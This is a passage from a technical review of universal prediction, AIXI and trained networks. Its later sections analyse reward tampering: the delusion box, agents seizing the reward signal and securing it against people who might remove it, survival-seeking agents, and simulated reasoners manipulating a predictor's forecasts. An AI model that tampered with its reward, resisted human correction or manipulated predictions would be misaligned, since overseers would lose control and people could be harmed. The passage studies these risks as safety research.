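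For a mixture of just these two hypotheses, the limit on extra log-loss is $\log_2 1{,}025$, or about 10 bits. The manipulators could use all 10 bits on a single forecast, giving the true outcome a probability of only 0.1 percent, or spread them over ten forecasts that each give it a probability of 1/2. After that, the honest hypothesis would dominate. The general limit of $h = 500$ bits allows about 50 errors as bad as the single forecast, if the mixture contains other hypotheses that would cause them. Fifty bad forecasts are a minor problem for a weather service, but a single bad forecast could be disastrous if it led someone to build a dangerous machine.

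Wyeth points out that departures at moments with long descriptions get little weight. At most about a million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so such moments become rare as time passes. The predictor should eventually learn that nobody intervenes, but Wyeth thinks the possibility of intervention could influence its predictions for many years.

A user might refuse to act whenever hypotheses with noticeable weight disagree. This helps only if the honest hypothesis is among them. If it is 30 bits behind, its share of the total weight is about one in a billion, and a threshold low enough to include it would probably stop the user from acting at all.

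Wentworth adds that the limit assumes a computable source, so it may fail if the predictor's own forecasts influence the data. Wentworth expects that a good theory of embedded agents would also solve the manipulation problem. A commenter doubts this, because a predictor with a reflective oracle seems equally vulnerable.

Wyeth considers the argument, when applied to agents, an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration. As with the dogmatic prior, AIXI may never test the simulators' threats. Promises are easier to test, because an agent that does what the simulators want can see whether the reward arrives. This explanation doesn't apply to passive forecasters, which may instead correct their errors too late.

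### Speed priors and trained predictors

A speed prior makes simulated civilizations less probable. Under the prior $S_{Kt}$, multiplying a program's running time by $10^{30}$ lowers its log-probability by about 100 bits. If the manipulators' universe takes that much longer to run than the honest hypothesis, and would be 10 bits ahead without the speed penalty, it ends up about 90 bits behind.

This is a strong objection to the original story, but it does not prove that speed priors are safe. The penalty grows only logarithmically with time, so a universe with unusually fast reasoners might still have enough weight to bias the predictions. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument about fast programs that search for another program and then run it. Finding the fastest possible program could lengthen the search, so the fastest combination of search and program might include a program that wastes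 some steps. That program could use those steps for manipulation.

A fixed time limit excludes simulated universes more firmly. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter therefore recommends the computable mixture described earlier, which limits the length and running time of its programs. Another replies that a search for good predictors may still find a program that is an efficient learner with its own goals. Such a program does not have to be part of a simulated universe, and the mixture's error bound would still allow it a few well-timed errors.

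Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review of Xu's essay that the problem could affect neural networks too. In Kosoy's view, a system is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are directly about its own inputs and actions, and it reasons well enough to work out which civilizations might simulate it. David Matolcsi also thinks that the universal prior is not essential, and *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) gives a more general argument that does not use it.

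No one has proved these extensions, and the calculation with $g$ and $m$ does not carry over directly to a trained network. No network can run a universe long enough for life to evolve, so a network would have to reach the same conclusions by abstract reasoning and then let them override its ordinary predictions. One participant in the discussion of Xu's essay adds that a predictor can be exploited in this way only if it is much weaker than the reasoners among its own hypotheses, which would mean it was using its computing power badly.

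## Do trained neural networks inherit the prediction results?

The best forecasts a trained neural network could make are those of a Bayesian mixture, even though the network has fixed weights and no list of programs to compare. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a May 2026 review by Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya and three colleagues, uses this fact to link universal prediction with current AI systems. Some of Solomonoff's guarantees then apply to trained networks, but the training data replaces the universal prior, and the guarantees hold only if training succeeds.

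### How training data becomes a prior

Suppose we train a network on records of coin tosses. Half the records come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9, and half from a coin that does so with probability 0.1. The network isn't told which coin produced each record. To minimize its average log-loss, it has to give the first toss a 0.5 chance of being 1. After seeing a 1, it should raise this to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and after two 1s to 0.89.

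Bayes' rule gives the same forecasts if each coin starts with a probability of 1/2. Those starting probabilities come from the data. If 99 percent of the records came from the first coin, the best first forecast would be 0.892.

In general, let $w(\nu)$ be the share of training sequences that come from source $\nu$, and let $\xi$ be the mixture of the sources with these weights. The average log-loss of any predictor $\pi$ is then

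$$\text{loss}(\pi) \;=\; H(\xi) + D(\xi \,\|\, \pi),$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the entropy of the mixture (the loss that no predictor can avoid) and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\xi$, so the mixture is the unique optimum. A network that reaches it performs amortized Bayesian prediction: training has built the Bayesian calculation into the weights, and a single forward pass carries it out.

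Dominance now depends on which sources the training mixture includes and how often each appears. If a source supplies one training sequence in a million, the ideal network's total log-loss on that source exceeds the best possible by at most $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 20 bits. There is no such limit for sources outside the mixture.

The argument also requires that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it, and neither is guaranteed. For example, no network of practical size can compute the Bayesian forecast when doing so would require breaking a cipher.

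### A small average gap can hide a large one

For a single source $\mu$, the expected log-loss of a trained network $\pi$ has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\tfrac{1}{\pi}\right] \;=\; \underbrace{H(\mu)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(\mu \,\|\, \xi)}_{\text{regret of the mixture}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\log\tfrac{\xi}{\pi}\right]}_{\text{approximation gap}}$$

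The entropy of 256 tosses of the first coin is about 120 bits. The mixture's regret is about 1 bit, because it initially assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two coins. The network's approximation gap is its loss beyond the resulting total of 121 bits.

The review writes the last term as the divergence of the network from the mixture. This is correct on average over the training sources, but it can be badly wrong for a single source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, worked out how large the error can be.

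Suppose a network's total divergence from the mixture is only 0.01 bits. Take a deterministic sequence whose opening has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. After this opening, the network might give the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 for 10,000 steps, although the mixture has already learned the pattern. This adds at most one bit of divergence per step, but only one training sequence in a million begins this way, so the average divergence is at most 0.01 bits. On this sequence, the network's squared errors add up to 5,000, while the ideal mixture's limit is about 14 for a source with a weight of one in a million.

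Li and Teng prove that the largest possible extra error on a source is the gap divided by the source's weight, up to a constant factor. For a universal mixture, dividing by the weight multiplies the gap by $2^K$, which is about $10^{30}$ for a source with a 100-bit description. However, the weighted average of the extra squared error over all sources is at most 0.693 times the gap, or 0.007 in the example.

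A good average benchmark score over many tasks is therefore weak evidence of performance on rare ones, whereas Solomonoff's theorem was valuable because it covered every source. Developers can protect performance on an important kind of task by giving it a larger share of the training data. Raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred lowers the gap's contribution by a factor of 10,000, provided that training still reaches the same overall accuracy.

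The bound also depends on the choice of universal machine. If two machines differ by at most $c$ bits in the complexity they assign to any source, switching from one machine's prior to the other's can multiply the gap's contribution to the bound by up to $4^c$, which is about a million for ten bits. With an exact mixture, the switch would add only a term proportional to $c$ to the bound.

### Networks compared with exact Bayesian algorithms

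For a few kinds of data, we can calculate the ideal forecasts and compare a network's forecasts with them. In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained on coin tosses matched the exact Bayesian forecasts on new coins. Its internal states also corresponded to counts of the two outcomes, which are all a Bayesian forecaster needs to remember.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on coins whose bias changes at unannounced moments. A good forecaster must estimate the current bias and detect when to discard its old estimate. The networks came within about a hundredth of a nat (0.014 bits) of the exact algorithm's total loss on 256 tosses, and their estimates reset quickly after a change. Networks trained with one pattern of changes did worse on another, as the exact algorithm for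 the first pattern does, because they had acquired the prior of their training data.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues then trained networks on variable-order Markov sources. In these sources, the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the values of those bits determine how many of them matter. For example, the next bit might depend only on the last bit if that bit was 1, but on the last three if it was 0. An algorithm called context tree weighting (CTW) computes the exact Bayesian forecasts. After training on 64 million sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer matched CTW on 6,000 new sequences, and the largest LSTM, an older recurrent design, came very close.

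These experiments show that ordinary training can reach the Bayesian optimum, at least when the sources are simple and training sequences are plentiful. They don't show that language models reach it, because nobody can calculate the exact mixture over the sources of internet text.

### Training on the output of random programs

If the training data determines a network's prior, we can try to give the network the universal prior by sampling its training data from that prior. Feeding random bits to a universal machine produces each output with its Solomonoff probability, so a perfect learner trained on enough of these outputs would become a universal predictor.

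Grau-Moya and colleagues did this with a small programming language of seven instructions. They ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and collected up to 256 symbols of output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so they drew programs from a distribution that favoured useful ones, which raised the yield 137-fold. They proved that sampling this way preserves universality under mild conditions, a result similar to Sterkenburg's theorem about biased coins.

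Larger networks predicted the outputs better. All of the networks beat a benchmark based on the length of the programs that produced the data, but the benchmark is loose. Training on random programs also helped a little on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions behind their convergence argument unrealistic and do not claim that their networks are universal. Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor can be universal.

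Newer work has extended the idea. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) reports that training on randomly computed data before seeing a task speeds up later learning, whatever the task. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues trained a small transformer to execute random programs step by step. It then ran human-written programs, including binary multiplication and a logic puzzle solver, with a scaffold that keeps its working notes short. This is evidence that training can produce general computation, but the transformer received the programs as input, whereas a universal predictor has to infer them from their output.

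In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two networks together from random starting weights. A generator writes programs for a universal machine, and a learner predicts the programs' output. The generator gets a reward for a program when learning from that program's output would move the learner's weights along the path they have recently taken. This favours patterns that extend what the learner can already learn. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything and the learner can learn nothing from them.

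Neither network trains on natural data, yet the learner's predictions of text, images, speech, music and computer code improve steadily as computation increases. The loss follows a power law, with exponents comparable to those of training on natural data. The exponents describe only the rate of improvement, so the loss itself may still be much higher than it would be after training on natural data. The researchers did use some natural text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

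Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on programs from a fixed universal prior, using the same programming language. These learners improved much more slowly than those trained by self-play. Both distributions can produce every computable pattern, so universality alone doesn't explain the success of self-play. With finite training, the weight each pattern gets matters greatly, as the earlier comparison of priors on a 1,000-bit record also suggested.

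### Language models as compressors

Prediction and compression are equivalent. Arithmetic coding stores a symbol in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits if the predictor gave it probability $p$, so a lower log-loss means a smaller file. Compression is therefore an indirect test of large models, for which no exact Bayesian answer is available. If a model trained on text has learned something general about finding patterns, it should also compress other kinds of data.

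Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 trained mainly on text. Chinchilla compressed small image patches to 43.4 percent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG and 30.3 percent for FLAC, the standard formats. The 2026 review gives weaker figures for Chinchilla, 48.0 and 21.0 percent, which still beat the standard formats.

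Unpacking the compressed file requires the network that compressed it. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while the test data was one gigabyte. David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues showed in 2025 that networks with up to 20 million parameters can beat standard compressors even when the parameters count towards the compressed size. But these small networks do well only on the kinds of data they trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar data seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and a few billion parameters, and nobody yet knows where or why.

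The ability of text-trained models to compress audio is also narrower than the 2023 results suggested. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) tested such models on music, bird recordings and speech, and the audio compressor FLAC did better in nearly every case. FLAC shrank one set of 8-bit bird recordings about sixfold, while the language model shrank it fourfold. The model did clearly better than FLAC on one set of spoken words and slightly better on one set of music. A good approximation to universal prediction should not fall this far behind FLAC on other recordings, since FLAC is a short program and any universal mixture would include its method.

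In a different test, Anian Ruoss and colleagues used chess to see whether a network could learn to approximate the result of a long calculation. They trained transformers on positions from 10 million games, each position labelled with an evaluation by the chess engine Stockfish 16. The networks played strongly and solved difficult puzzles without searching through future moves. Memorization can't explain this, because almost all the test positions were new. Even the largest network, with 270 million parameters, was still weaker than Stockfish, so an approximation gap remained.

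### Longer sequences and reordered examples

The networks that matched CTW had trained on sequences of 256 bits. When Grau-Moya and colleagues tested them on 1,024 bits, the transformers failed and the LSTMs got only somewhat worse. CTW works on sequences of any length. The review suggests that the transformers failed because they had never seen the signals that mark later positions during training.

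The failure shows that "coverage" has to include sequence length as well as sources. The sources were the same as in training, and each had positive weight in the mixture, but the training objective didn't include predictions past step 256. Solomonoff's bound covers infinitely many future steps, while the argument for trained networks applies only up to the length of the training sequences. Li and Teng leave the extension to longer sequences as an open problem.

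Large language models also fail a test that every Bayesian forecaster should pass when the order of the data carries no information. The test checks the martingale property, which requires the current forecast to equal the average of the possible forecasts after the next observation. In the example with two coins, the first forecast is 0.5. It rises to 0.82 after a 1 and falls to 0.18 after a 0, which average to 0.5. If a network's forecast instead moved to 0.82 or 0.30, the average would be 0.56, so its own probabilities would imply that the forecast will rise on average.

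In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this property in the leading models of the time. Networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction come closer to satisfying it. *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025) reports that such networks become slightly too confident during the first few steps and roughly satisfy the property after that.

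In reply, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), by Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, attributes much of the trouble to the way transformers encode position. Reordering the same examples can change a transformer's forecasts even when the order is irrelevant. The researchers also found that the forecasts are closer to Bayesian ones than to those of a rule that simply repeats the observed frequencies. This is weak support, because the frequency rule forecasts poorly when data are scarce. After three 1s, it gives another 1 a probability of 1, whereas Laplace's rule gives it 0.8.

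The violations don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees Bayesian forecasts only at the optimum. They also may not measure how far a model is from that optimum. When people make up coin tosses, they switch between heads and tails too often, so the order of tosses in text does carry information, and a perfect predictor of internet text could fail the test for that reason.

### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

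So far, the network has only been used to predict. Using it as an agent that chooses actions creates a new problem, which Pedro Ortega and colleagues described in 2021 as causal delusion.

Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors. An expert who knows where it is plays many games, and a network learns to predict the records. In the records, the expert opens each door half the time and always finds the prize. The network then plays by sampling from its own predictions, with no information about where the prize is. It opens the left door with probability 1/2. After it outputs "left", it predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because the expert found the prize every time he opened the left door, but the true chance is 1/2.

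The network predicted the expert perfectly. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize, but the network wrongly treats its own choice as evidence too. In causal inference terms, it uses the probability of the prize given that someone opened the left door, instead of the probability given that the network opens the door itself. AIXI avoids this error because its hypotheses take actions as inputs, but joint AIXI can make it.

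The review links this problem to a wider weakness of language models as agents. On one benchmark, models could explain the best strategy for tic-tac-toe but failed to follow it, and up to a million tokens of expert play often didn't help. The review concludes that interactive performance "remains brittle as of (early) 2026".

That remark was soon out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at high effort.

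This progress refutes any claim that networks which begin as text predictors can't become capable agents. It doesn't refute the theory of causal delusions, which concerns models that learn only from records of others. Companies also train their agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and sees the results, and the review itself names interaction as the cure. (Whether such training produces agents that pursue reward is a separate question.)

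### Ortega's imitation agent

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, proposes a remedy within the theory. The agent has a universal mixture over programs that generate whole interactions, including the actions. It follows two rules:

- Only the world's responses change the weights of the hypotheses. The agent's own actions never do.
- To act, the agent samples from the mixture's forecast of which action comes next.

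In the game with the doors, suppose one hypothesis puts the prize on the left and another, with equal weight, puts it on the right. When the agent opens the left door, the weights stay equal, so it correctly predicts the prize with probability 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter's hybrid version of joint AIXI updates its weights the same way.

The agent has no reward to maximize, so Ortega judges it by how closely it follows a pattern. Imagine a stream of questions. After each one, a coin toss decides whether the world writes the answer or the agent has to. The target is the answer that the world would have written. The theorem states that the total expected divergence between the agent's answers and this target is finite:

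$$\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}[D_t] \;\le\; r \,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world, and $r$ is an upper limit on the probability that the agent has to write the answer itself. If the true world has a weight of $2^{-100}$ and a fair coin decides whether the agent or the world writes each answer, the total is at most 69. If each question also has one correct answer, the agent makes at most 69 mistakes on average over all time. If the agent has to write nine answers in ten, the limit rises to 624, because the agent sees fewer answers from the world.

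The proof begins with Solomonoff's bound, which limits the total divergence on the answers that come from the world. A coin toss decides which questions are left to the agent. The toss doesn't depend on what the answer will be, so those questions are no harder on average than the others. The bound therefore applies to them too, multiplied by the odds that a question is left to the agent. Because new questions can keep arriving forever, an agent that makes finitely many mistakes can't just be memorizing answers.

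The guarantee depends on the coin toss. If a teacher answers the easy questions and leaves the hard ones to the agent, the agent's success in predicting the teacher is weak evidence of how good its own answers will be. The guarantee also fails if the agent can tell in advance which questions it will have to answer, since it might learn one pattern for watching and another for acting. The agent imitates bad patterns as faithfully as good ones, and Ortega does not claim that it will earn high reward or be safe.

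The remedy also leaves some delusions in place, because it corrects the weights of the hypotheses but not errors inside a single hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that the prize is always behind whichever door someone opens fits all of the expert's games. Ignoring the agent's own choices doesn't refute it, and the agent has to open an empty door to find out that it is false. The theory therefore still depends on interaction. According to the review, nobody has yet tested Ortega's proposal in an experiment.

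### Data or architecture?

On the account so far, networks predict well because their training data covers so much. A rival explanation is that networks favour simple functions even before training, because far more settings of the weights seem to produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds theoretical support, arguing that keeping a network's weights small, a standard part of training, amounts to a very strong preference for short programs. It also notes the usual dependence on the choice of programming language.

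This explanation addresses why large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data, which classical statistics does not explain. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that the appeal to simplicity only seems to solve this puzzle. Classical theorems depend on the size of the class from which a learner picks its model, whether or not the individual models are simple. With 10,000 independent examples and a class of 1,000 models, the error rates on training data and new data differ by at most about 0.023 for every model in the class, with 95 percent confidence. For a class of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ models, the same formula gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative because error rates can never differ by more than 1.

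The new accounts point instead to the simplicity of the model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new data, and that the familiar word "simplicity" makes this gap easy to overlook. A textbook bound does favour individual models with short descriptions, but like the guarantee for Bayesian mixtures, it holds for any description language we fix in advance.

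The missing step is the assumption that the world's patterns are simple in the sense that networks favour. Sterkenburg therefore regards the discovery of a simplicity bias as only a starting point for an explanation.

Networks also don't always find the simplest rule that fits the data. Suppose the label of a 100-bit string is 1 when an odd number of the bits in some hidden subset are 1. The rule takes about 100 bits to write down, and linear algebra usually recovers it from slightly more than 100 examples. Gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps, typically fails if the subset is large. A guess that is wrong about even one bit of the subset does no better than chance, so getting closer to the right subset doesn't improve the predictions. Solomonoff's mixture would learn this rule quickly because it includes every program, even those that are hard to reach by gradual improvement.

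Two of the experiments above help separate the explanations. Cowsik and colleagues kept the programming language fixed and changed how they chose the programs, and the learner's progress on natural data changed greatly. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the same data. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM made nearly the same predictions at the trained length, but very different ones on longer sequences. The data seems to determine what a well-trained network predicts on the kinds of sequence it has seen, and the architecture seems to determine what it predicts on other kinds. For language models, the review leaves open whether the data or the architecture accounts for their success on new tasks, because nobody can clearly say which tasks internet text already contains.

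## Would a real agent take control of its own reward?

Reward reaches an agent through something physical, such as a cable, a file or a grading program, and a capable agent may be able to change that mechanism. AIXI would do so if it expected more reward that way, because reward is all it maximizes. It is less clear that an agent trained with reward would do the same.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, modelled the problem with a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At every step the agent sends the box a small program, and the box runs it on the next percept before passing the result to the agent. The agent can therefore leave its percepts unchanged or replace them with any others.

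Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents that are all built like AIXI but maximize different things.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in its percepts | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes, if it can fake the observations sooner than it can reach the goal |
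| Prediction seeker | The number of percepts it predicts correctly | Yes, to make its percepts predictable |
| Knowledge seeker | The number of hypotheses it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box would hide the information it is after |

The reinforcement learner doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box and $\bar r$ the reward it expects per step without using it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

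$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work pays 0.5 per step, the threshold is 67 percent. If it pays 0.9, the threshold is 91 percent.

This calculation uses only $p$ and $\bar r$, so it works for any prior. It doesn't need a long horizon either, since the box gives reward immediately. But the agent has to come to believe in the box, and Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to do so. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never learn about the box.

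The goal seeker and the prediction seeker can no longer see their surroundings when they use the box, because they have to overwrite their observations. The reinforcement learner only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still see. This matters once the world can damage the agent. In a second model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau examine a special case in which the only alternative program is a simpleton that always receives a reward of 0. An optimal reinforcement learner then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code is intact, so it behaves like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue this informally rather than prove it as a theorem, and they assume the agent already knows its environment.

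Not every universal agent would deceive itself. The knowledge seeker would not, and neither would the kind of agent Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, which *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends as the natural remedy. Hibbard defines utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its percepts. A cleaning robot of this kind predicts that covering its camera would leave the room dirty, so it gains nothing by doing so. Its model has to be accurate, but an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as failing to recognize a pistol.

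Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, describe related design principles, such as having an agent judge future events by its current reward function. Such an agent has no reason to replace that function with a more generous one, because the replacement would achieve nothing by its current standards. The conclusion that an agent will tamper therefore depends on the assumption that it maximizes the reward signal it will receive.

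### An agent that tests what its reward means

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that has to learn what produces its reward. In the main example, a magic box displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward.

Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses, one that reward equals the number on the box and another that it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. Since the reward does come from the camera, the agent receives 1, which refutes the first hypothesis. More generally, if people send a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation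 can refute that.

The argument rests on six assumptions, which in paraphrase are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large prior bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the signal.
4. Testing the difference costs little.
5. Its actions are rich enough that it can probably do anything we have no theoretical reason to call impossible.
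6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in a contest that can be won.

The first four lead to the test. Suppose honest work pays 0.6 per step and the test takes one step. If reward follows the camera, the agent gets 1 during the test and can keep getting it. Otherwise it gets 0 for that step and returns to work. With a discount factor of 0.9, the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 13 percent. With a factor of 0.99 the threshold is 1.5 percent, and for an agent that looks only one step ahead the threshold is 60 percent.

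The last two assumptions lead to conflict with people, who may take the paper away. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance per step that they do so and then withhold all reward. Keeping the paper in place is worth 0.92 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, so that agent starts at once. To an agent with a factor of 0.99, it is worth only 0.50, less than honest work. If the second agent could lower the risk to 0.1 percent per step, the value would rise to 0.91. It therefore has much more to gain than the first agent from securing the signal before it starts, which fits the earlier finding that a patient agent will wait for a better opportunity.

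No security is perfect, and more resources could always lower the risk a little further. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

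### Which premises the argument needs

Very little of this depends on AIXI's particular prior.

| Step | Universal prior | Reward maximization | Long horizon | Rich actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect that reward follows the signal | Only some weight on this hypothesis | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Test the suspicion | Not needed | Needed | Lowers the threshold | Enough to disturb the signal |
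| Take over the signal | Not needed | Needed | Not needed if it is quick and safe | Needed |
| Secure it against people | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, with enough skill to win |

The table doesn't list unlimited computation because the first assumption requires only human-level hypotheses. The argument requires the reward channel to be a part of the world that the agent can reach, but it doesn't require the agent's computations to be separate from the world. A chess program whose only actions are legal moves doesn't satisfy the fifth assumption, however well it plays.

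The third assumption is the most vulnerable to the earlier results on priors. If the prior gave the camera hypothesis a weight of one in a million, the agent in the example would not run the test. Simplicity weighting makes such a bias unlikely, because "the number the camera sees" is about as easy to describe as "the number on the box", but some universal machines would still produce it.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the argument's conclusion, including short horizons, imitation, risk aversion and learning goals from people's behaviour, and they have concerns about each. The most common objection is that the agents companies train may not maximize reward.

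### What training with reward does

Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power-seeking came up earlier, made this objection in a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. AIXI calculates reward and compares it across plans, whereas the usual algorithms for training a network use reward to make the network's recent behaviour more or less likely. The network may never represent that reward.

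Suppose a network in training usually chooses among ordinary routes through a task, but has a one-in-a-billion chance per episode of tampering with its reward. The probability that it tampers at least once in a million episodes is about 0.1 percent. If it never tampers, training can't reinforce tampering, however large the reward would have been. AIXI doesn't need to tamper by chance first, because it can use its model to predict what tampering would lead to.

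*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates both sides of this in a small simulation. A policy chooses from a fixed set of actions and is rewarded only for their quality, but some actions also carry a trait. The trait becomes more common during training when it tends to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tends to accompany poor quality. A trait that none of the available actions displays can't become more or less common, even if it would go with high reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motivations, since the reward function can only evaluate those that the model tries out.

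The changes in the simulation closely follow the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its covariance with success. Suppose half of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader, and these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the rest average 0.5. If one round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises from 50 to 58 percent, even though the reward function has no term for it.

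Trained agents have also come to pursue things other than reward. In a 2022 experiment, an agent earned reward by collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features of the training tasks strongly influenced how the agents behaved there.

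Turner's objection shows that training an agent with reward does not imply that the agent maximizes reward. The objection is weaker against systems that plan explicitly with a learned model of reward, which are closer to what Cohen and colleagues describe. It also does not rule out that training could produce a reward maximizer anyway.

### When could reward-seeking spread?

The objection has a parallel in evolution, a comparison that also comes up in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies, yet it produced people who want food, sex and company rather than copies of their genes. Training might likewise produce agents that care about many things that coincided with reward, but not about reward itself.

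The analogy is weaker for a language model. Our ancestors couldn't have wanted to spread their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has read about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before its training with reward begins, so it already thinks about the grader at the start, though perhaps rarely.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when such thinking would become dominant. Each attempt at a task either does or doesn't involve reasoning about how to get reward, with a separate skill level for each approach. The approach that gets more reward becomes more common, and the one used more improves faster. Both can eventually reach perfect scores. In the extreme case, a network could memorize a table of good actions for every training environment and never think about reward, so even endless training need not produce a reward-seeker.

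In a single environment, reward-seeking wins out over direct skills if it starts ahead and they don't catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster. Adding environments favors reward-seeking if what the model learns about pleasing graders in one carries over to the others.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the early advantage in one environment multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by 7.4 before direct skills catch up. A model that starts with a 0.1 percent share of reward-seeking attempts ends with 0.7 percent. Now suppose there are ten environments, and half of each gain carries over to every other environment. The odds then grow by a factor of 7.4^5.5, or about 60,000, and the share ends at 98 percent.

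The result depends on how well skills transfer between environments. If direct skills transferred better than reward-seeking, more variety could favour them instead. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments but has nothing to do with reward. The model also assumes that improving one way of working doesn't improve the other, which its author calls unrealistic. A commenter suggests adding a penalty for maintaining each skill, since learning to think about graders isn't worthwhile if it only works by drawing on ordinary skill.

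In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turned this kind of reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes numerically which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on language models across several training pipelines. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

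### Do reinforcement learners converge towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs, a safety organization where Wyeth works, announced in 2026 that it would study AI risk through variants of AIXI. In its founding statement, the organization says it believes that reinforcement learners with long horizons, which keep learning as they act, converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. Its researchers say this claim needs to be made more rigorous, and they are unsure how close the convergence is or what path it takes. Open questions include how agents should reason about themselves as they improve and how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses.

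A commenter replied that the statement conflates two claims. The commenter finds it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but says it doesn't follow that AI systems trained by popular methods will converge this way as they grow more capable.

The commenter's reason is that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers have. Developers use reward as a signal to produce the behaviour they want, and a training method is useful if the signal works. In AIXI's problem, reward is the quantity to maximize, not a way to convey what anyone wants. On this view, it isn't surprising that Cohen and colleagues' agents ignore what people mean by their rewards.

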